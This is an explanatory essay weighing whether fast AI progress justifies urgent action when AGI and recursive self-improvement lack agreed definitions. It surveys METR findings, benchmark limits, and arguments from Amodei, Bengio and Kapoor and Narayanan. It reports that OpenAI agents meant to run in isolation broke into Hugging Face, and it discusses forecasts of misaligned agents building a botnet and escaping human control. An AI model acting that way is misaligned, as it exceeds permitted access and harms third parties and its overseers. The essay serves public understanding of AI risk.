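# Is AI dangerous enough for urgent action when AGI and recursive self-improvement have no agreed definition?

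## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. A few companies build the most capable systems, which have improved quickly for several years. Researchers, companies and lawmakers now argue over whether the speed of improvement makes AI so dangerous that it requires urgent action. Two central terms in the argument, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), have no agreed definition.

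In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), capability there is rising about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called this the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.)

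Yet there is no agreement on what this progress is leading to. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The leading companies also define recursive self-improvement differently, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

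### Models, training, agents and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-6 Astra was one when it was released. Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs built around a huge set of adjustable numbers. A company sets these numbers through training rather than by hand. Training has two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in many passages of text. After each guess, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the correct word becomes more likely next time. A program that has learned some chemistry will do better at guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Researchers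 track the model's prediction error, which they call "loss."

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more common. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as helpful, honest and harmless assistants among the things models learn at this stage. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A loss curve can therefore leave out much of what makes a finished model useful or dangerous.

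Both stages use computing power, or "compute." A company can get a better model by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute.

A model on its own produces little besides text. An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. Someone gives it a goal, the model writes a command, other software runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the work is finished or the agent gets stuck. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that until about 2025 its staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors. Now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some written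 context and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, gives a model the code of a real project and a real bug report. The model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check whether it works. Anthropic reports that scores rose from low single-digit percentages to nearly full marks in two years. Researchers call such a benchmark "saturated". It can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, so they have to build a harder one.

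Benchmark scores need careful reading because they can depend on the test conditions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, uses the word "evaluation" for the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, and treats the benchmark as one part of that process. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra was tested in two ways on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone could cite the higher score to argue that Astra had mastered such puzzles, or the lower one to argue that it had a long way to go.

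Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has become a different kind of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, likewise declined to call Astra AGI. METR's estimate is similarly limited because the doubling concerns well-specified tasks, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI may be improving at a different pace on messier work.

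### Three disputed terms

Some working definitions are necessary, if only to have something to disagree with.

Artificial general intelligence is AI with broad abilities at about human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI.

People dispute all three. They dispute AGI partly because the term combines breadth of ability with level of ability. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People who agree on every fact about existing models can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can say it arrived several years ago, while someone who requires human-level performance at everything people do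 can say it has not arrived yet.

People disagree about how much human involvement the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) allows. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune explains that "leading" meant Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. Some people count any contribution by AI to better AI as RSI, which includes this work and the more modest help that models gave programmers years ago. Others require full autonomy, and supervised work on 26% of research and development falls some way short of that. Anthropic uses the strict definition, a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet."

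### Capability, power, danger and harm

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating capability, power, danger and harm as one thing. Capability is what a system can do, which benchmarks are meant to measure. Power is what a system can reach and what people allow it to do, including which computers and accounts it can use, how much money it can spend, and whose approval it needs. Danger combines how likely damage is with how bad it would be. Harm is damage that has already happened. Evidence about any one of these is at best indirect evidence about the others.

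Finding flaws in software is a good example. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks of a project to secure important software, which is a lot of capability. But suppose the model runs on a sealed computer with no internet connection and can only report flaws to the software's maintainers. It then has no more power than a much weaker model on the same machine. Whether danger rises or falls depends on who repairs the flaws and how fast. The world's software becomes safer if the maintainers fix the flaws before attackers find them. If they fall behind, attackers with similar tools will have many targets, though harm occurs only when someone breaks in. Falling behind is a real concern because Anthropic says repair has already replaced discovery as the bottleneck.

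Connecting the same model to the internet and letting it act on what it finds would make it much more dangerous without changing its score on any benchmark.

Capability and power are not completely separate. A system that excels at finding flaws might find one in the sealed computer it runs on, and so gain power that nobody chose to give it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Giving a system little to work with therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. A capability score is also not enough to judge how dangerous a system is, because so much depends on access, safeguards and other people.

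Some evaluations can assess danger more directly than a benchmark can. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes "threat simulations." To study the risk of a biological attack, evaluators could ask novices to carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps, with and without access to a model, and measure how much the model raises their rate of success. That increase is more informative than the model's score on a biology exam, but it doesn't account for how many people would attempt an attack or what else would prevent them from succeeding.

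Power can also be measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents' actions as separate measures. The two could change independently, so a company's oversight could weaken while AI's share of its research stayed flat.

METR's own work shows how much judgments of capability and danger can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day as its study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because AI development can accelerate while current models still pose little risk, although the acceleration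 is a reason to keep monitoring that risk.

The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea behind recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 1965. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Scribner (2026) quotes that passage in *What "RSI" means* and takes a similar view, that the fear concerns RSI combined with a loss of human control and that reaching RSI would not be dangerous by itself.

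### Dividing the question

Whether AI is dangerous enough for urgent action is really several questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether AI progress is accelerating is a question of measurement, and answering it requires specifying which abilities are measured, in whose models, and against what earlier period.

Past measurements alone cannot settle whether the acceleration will continue, because that depends on what is causing it. If AI is doing more and more of the research that improves AI, progress may keep getting faster. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but lists ways one could happen. Returns from larger training runs could diminish, chips or electricity could run short, or good research judgment might turn out to be something that more computing power cannot provide.

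Whether faster progress leads to danger depends on how powerful AI systems become and how well safeguards work. People can accept every measurement of acceleration and still think the danger is manageable, or doubt the acceleration and still worry a great deal about the models that exist today.

Finally, the lack of agreed definitions is a serious problem for some claims in this debate and irrelevant to others. One way to tell which is to remove the disputed word from a claim and see what is left. METR's estimate loses nothing, because it compares two rates of improvement and does not depend on the term "AGI." A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 has almost no content until the forecaster explains what would count as AGI. The problem is even worse for a law against superintelligence, because a court would have to apply it to an actual machine. Pointing out the lack of definitions therefore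 does not answer someone whose worry rests on the measured speed of improvement, although that speed does not show how close a model is to AGI.

There are three broad positions on these questions. The first is that the evidence already justifies an immediate halt or something close to it. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, wants development halted almost immediately. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls for a pause until alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and security are much better. The second position is that the alarm goes beyond the evidence. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, regard AGI as a vague label that helps technology executives avoid accountability, while other critics see the recursive self-improvement milestone as mainly the automation of coding. A third,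 intermediate position is to set measured thresholds in advance and take precautions when a model reaches one, which Open Philanthropy considers compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a version of the threshold approach. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan responded on December 4, 2026, by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three drawbacks of using loss to set such limits.

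## The case for urgent concern now

People who want urgent action on AI disagree about what the action should be, but most of them share an argument. Pieced together from what they have written and said since the summer of 2026, it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system is dangerous because of what it can do, whatever people call it.
2. AI capability is growing faster than people's means of controlling it.
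3. Some of the possible outcomes could never be reversed.
4. Precautions take years to build.
5. Therefore, anyone who waits for an agreed definition of AGI or recursive self-improvement before acting will act too late.

This argument reached a wide public within one week. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was quitting. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling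 with our lives*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

### Is capability outrunning control?

The danger of an AI system depends on its abilities, access and safeguards, not on what it is called. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic, although by Anthropic's own strict definition it has not happened yet. Researchers don't need to agree on a definition to check his underlying claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

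The claim that control is falling behind is harder to check, and most of the support for it comes from people who build the systems. Amodei concedes that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models (Olson 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

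These are striking admissions, but no unit measures both capability and control, so saying that one is advancing "faster" than the other is a judgment. Understanding of AI models could be improving quickly and still be falling further behind their capabilities. Slow improvement might also be enough for the models that exist.

Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. That suspicion is reasonable when a company is preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was. It fits Coxon less well, since he said he was leaving the industry, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, gave a better reply on September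 23. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behavior of recent AI agents. If he is right, people can judge that evidence without trusting the companies.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is one such case, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable group of agents that is just as misaligned. He writes that in 6 to 12 months, such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

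This forecast has dates, roughly March to September 2027, and no disputed terms, which is rare in this debate. Its weakness is that Amodei assumes capability rises while misalignment stays the same, so the forecast depends on companies failing to fix what went wrong in July. And because he describes what agents could do, their not doing so in 2027 would not show that he was mistaken.

### Outcomes that nobody could reverse

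A botnet of that size would be a disaster, but people could eventually clean up the computers and rebuild. Amodei's most concrete scenario therefore gives little support to the premise about irreversible outcomes. That premise depends on extinction, or on people permanently losing the ability to correct or shut down AI systems.

Hubinger's estimate concerns extinction. He considers current models low-risk. He worries about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the condition that the danger arises without proper safeguards. So people who share Hubinger's view and call AI extremely dangerous today mean that the present course of development is dangerous. They can agree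 with METR that the models of mid-July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk.

Someone might reach a figure like Hubinger's 10%, which he gave as a personal view in a social media post, by multiplying several probabilities. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, a 40% chance of escaping human control if it arrives, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it escapes. Multiplying the three gives 12%. (These inputs are invented and are not Hubinger's.) Halving any one of them halves the result. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore give very different estimates if they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

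An estimate of extinction within a decade is partly a forecast of when a particular kind of AI will exist, so the forecaster needs some idea of what kind. The abilities the forecaster has in mind, such as defeating every attempt to shut the system down, matter more than the word "superintelligence".

### Why precautions might come too late

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher writing for himself, gives the basic reason for urgency in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do much of this safety work, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. But he argues that even if AI does most or all of the work, the amount of time it has still matters.

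In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that governments move much more slowly than AI. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. As a historical example, Bengio cites the United States' 1946 offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, a plan that failed within a year.

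An international agreement on AI would also require ways to check that countries comply. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants countries to invest more in hardware verification, meaning technology for checking how AI chips are used. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, argues that this could make possible a future deal including both China and the United States. If such tools take years to develop, countries that start only after agreeing to a deal will have no way to enforce it. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs made a similar point in a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier," writing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

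Some precautions are much quicker, however. The plan in Amodei's September essay has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
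- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The premise that precautions take years is true mainly of precautions that bind everyone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and had begun working with them by November. Coordination between competing companies is slower because some forms of it are legally difficult without government support, and agreement with authoritarian governments is harder still.

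Action can also come too early. Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn much more from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

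Waiting for a definition means acting too late only if there is something useful to do without one. Embedded evaluators would be useful, since they can report an incident without knowing whether the model responsible is an AGI. The Future of Life Institute's main demand is less straightforward. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. To comply, a company would have to decide which uses of AI in its own research count, such as whether the limit covers a model that finds bugs in training code or only one that designs experiments. Although people can worry about recursive self-improvement before that is settled, enforcing a limit requires an answer.

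### How much to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues for "pacing" AI development. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Among other measures, he proposes a law with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Because the law would target only "full" self-improvement, companies could keep using AI in their research.

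Bengio rejects the race as a reason not to slow down, whether the rival is China or another American company. He told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose to. He wants developers to convince independent experts that a system is safe, both before they train it and before they deploy it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026, he appealed directly to the staff of the leading companies. He acknowledged that they have real reasons to stay, including better access to information and resources, but argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in where these people go, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI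 that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacks people like them.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also said private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

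Hubinger accepts much of this and has stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best. He and Coxon agree that the danger is grave but have made different choices about whether to keep working at a leading company.

More people called for action through the autumn. In October, 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Several heads of government called for control of frontier models, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. In November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published a statement about the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including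 Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The number of people raising the concern makes it harder to dismiss as eccentric or as one company's marketing, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

### Comparing a needless delay with a catastrophe

People who want to act before the evidence is complete argue that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Slowing AI down would lose some time if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but carrying on could lose everything if it turned out to be real. A small probability of catastrophe could therefore outweigh a near-certain delay.

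How small? That depends on the numbers, and every number in the following example is invented.

Suppose AI would soon prevent 20 million deaths a year by speeding up medicine. A two-year delay would then mean 40 million more deaths. Suppose also that going ahead without delay carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and that safety work during the two years would cut that risk by one-fifth.

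The delay costs 40 million lives and saves, on average, *p* × 1/5 × 8 billion. If *p* is 10%, the expected saving is 160 million lives, four times the cost. If *p* is 1%, the expected saving is 16 million lives, and the delay does more harm than good. The choice flips where the two sides are equal:

*p* × 1/5 × 8,000 million = 40 million, so *p* = 2.5%

On these numbers, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3% should favor the delay, and someone who puts it at 2% should oppose it. The flipping point moves a great deal, though, with the assumption about how much good the delay would do:

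| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Probability of catastrophe at which the choice flips |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5% |
| One-half | 1% |
| One-fifth | 2.5% |
| One-twentieth | 10% |

What a delay would achieve deserves at least as much debate as the probability of catastrophe, which tends to get more attention. An estimate slightly above 10%, like Hubinger's, easily justifies a delay that removes half of the risk but barely justifies one that removes a twentieth. A delay could even raise the risk if careful developers slowed down and a reckless one took the lead, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it. This is why Amodei insists on coordination and refuses to endorse a pause.

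The flipping point also depends on the size of the catastrophe. In the main example, it would rise from 2.5% to 25% if the catastrophe killed 800 million people instead of everyone. It would fall, perhaps very far, if we also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent.

A needless delay isn't fully reversible either. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. The deaths of the 40 million people in the example would be as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe. But the survivors of a needless delay could recognize their mistake and resume development with two more years of knowledge about AI. The calculation leaves out the value of that knowledge, so it somewhat understates the case for delay.

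### Two objections

This reasoning seems to rule out any new technology, because someone can always imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it would seem to justify a ban. People could have made the same argument against electricity.

The case for urgency applies only where a single failure could be final and capability is outgrowing control, and most technologies don't meet these conditions. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers fix the design. The loss is terrible for those involved, but everyone else survives to learn from it. Amodei's view of 2023 is some evidence that this reasoning doesn't always lead to a call for slowing down, since he applied it to earlier models and concluded that a slowdown would have achieved little.

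Slowing a technology also does not have to mean stopping it. Governments license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and patients still get new drugs and airlines still fly. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI in the same way and to require liability insurance. He has compared the guardrails he wants to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

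I think this reply succeeds for licensing and for pacing.

The argument does not justify Bengio's remark to the companies' staff that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Nobody can prove that a powerful AI system carries no risk, but nobody can prove that of a nuclear power station either, and regulators still license them. Amodei accepts that people can never reduce the risks to precisely zero. A workable version of the argument therefore has to accept some level of risk, and its supporters have mostly not said what that level is.

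The other objection, that the probabilities are guesses, is correct. Nobody has past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the chance that one would kill everyone, and a figure like 10% can make a hunch look like a measurement.

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The influence developers have over the risk is a good reason to work on safety, but it makes a single estimate of the probability of extinction less informative, because the estimate includes a guess about how people will behave.

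The decision requires knowing only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the flipping point, not its precise value. If a delay would remove all of the risk in the example, someone who can say only that the probability is between 1% and 30% already knows enough to decide, because the whole range is above 0.5%. If the delay would remove only a twentieth of the risk, the same range leaves the question open. Those who want to continue at full speed are also guessing, either that the probability is low or that a delay would do little good.

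Still, the severity of an outcome is not enough to justify urgent action. If the imagined loss is large enough, the probability needed to justify acting falls so low that policy could be based on any far-fetched story. To rule out such stories, people need evidence of how the catastrophe would come about. For AI, that means evidence that systems are gaining dangerous abilities faster than developers are learning to control them.

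## The case that the alarm goes beyond the evidence

Someone can accept that AI is improving quickly and still think the alarm is overdone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend a careful version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep rising fast, but argue that how soon society feels the effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly the technology improves.

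The "quadrant" comes from a chart that places people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Some people take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both assume that the models' capability alone determines what happens. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want technology to fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

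### Capability and its effects move at different speeds

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. If a new drug took four years to discover and eight years to test on patients (the numbers are invented), an AI system that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. A system ten times as capable would do no better. To go any faster, someone would have to shorten the trials, perhaps by replacing some with computer simulations that regulators trust. Kapoor and colleagues complain that skeptics tend to point out the bottleneck and stop there, when the useful work is in easing it.

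In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products each have their own speed limit. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line.

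The harm from mistakes can also limit how fast AI improves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data that improved the cars further, but it took them more than two decades because errors on the road do so much harm.

Some evidence also supports this view of AI. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to look like by 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits the theory. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is *not* normal, also accepts that its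 effects on jobs have been slow. He noted that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

People who favor urgent action answer that the past is a poor guide here. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. These are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the logical objection that gradual effects do not show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. This is correct, since a technology can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

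A much better reply is that AI can be dangerous before it is widely adopted. A company may need years to reorganize around AI, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They now say that slow adoption supports only their claims about jobs, and that their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

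The concession matters because most defenders are organizations. A hospital has to learn about a flaw, test the repair and install it without shutting down equipment that patients need. Institutions change slowly, which protects jobs from AI but also leaves hospitals exposed to it. This reply rests partly on evidence, since Anthropic has already found that software flaws take longer to repair than to discover.

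The July break-in at Hugging Face is also a problem for the theory. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development is less of a worry. They had also argued that an organization would give a system access to important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. But OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It had not deployed them, and nobody had decided to trust them with access to another company's computers. The incident shows that a model can cause trouble outside the company that developed it before anyone chooses to release it, though the damage was too small to show that a catastrophe is likely.

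### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In slides about the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades." On preparedness for catastrophic risks, he wrote, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Kapoor and Narayanan's tone has since changed. In September 2026, they devoted more than 13,000 words to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), and looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were calling for "dramatic institutional change" and describing resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defense against AI risks. Recursive self-improvement has also become more important to them. In the 2025 essay, they wrote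 that it might be possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda.

They have kept the underlying theory, including the claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. For example, a model cannot shorten a clinical trial by redesigning itself.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. By "speculative" they meant that the true risk might be zero, and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 is a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter.

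The comparison is useful, but astronomers had seven years to take more measurements. If researchers need longer to understand misalignment than companies need to build these systems, the measurements will come too late. That reply depends on a forecast of how soon such systems will exist.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Some work can be checked for correctness, such as writing a program to pass a set of tests or proving a theorem. Other work, such as choosing a legal strategy or deciding which research question deserves a year of effort, has no single correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at these two kinds of work. Most evaluations of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can check, so if Kapoor and colleagues are right, these evaluations make recursive self-improvement seem closer than it is.

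To test this, Kapoor, Narayanan and a larger team ran what they call shadow evaluations, which they describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They found two AI papers that researchers had written but not yet published, and asked those researchers to write down the main question each paper set out to answer. Agents running on frontier models then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer the same questions without seeing the papers. The researchers then reviewed the agents' work.

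The reviewers rejected both papers. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents abandoned those directions on the basis of poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats and carried on. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of time or money does not seem to explain the failure.

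This is real evidence that the agents lacked research judgment, but the study was small, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge all this, and add that they recruited collaborators who disagree with them because they are known for a particular position in the debate. The study also cannot show that the chasm is growing, because that would take measurements from at least two dates. The models it tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, but Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the study regularly with newer ones.

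Someone who expects rapid self-improvement can reply that the results of much AI research can be checked. For instance, engineers can measure whether a change makes training cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect quick progress on such tasks, but they doubt it will be enough for explosive progress. People who call for urgent action suspect it might be, and both views are forecasts.

The gap is less reassuring about danger, because AI could remain a poor judge of research questions for years and still become extremely good at cyberattacks. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. People who call for urgent action have evidence of this danger, including the thousands of serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

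### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. In practice, many copies of a model write code, automated tests grade it, and people decide what to work on and what counts as better. The term instead suggests a single machine that examines itself and builds something better. Salvaggio argues that any loop of improvement needs a signal that tells good changes from bad ones. Tests provide that signal for code, but nobody has an equally good substitute for human judgment in choosing a new research direction.

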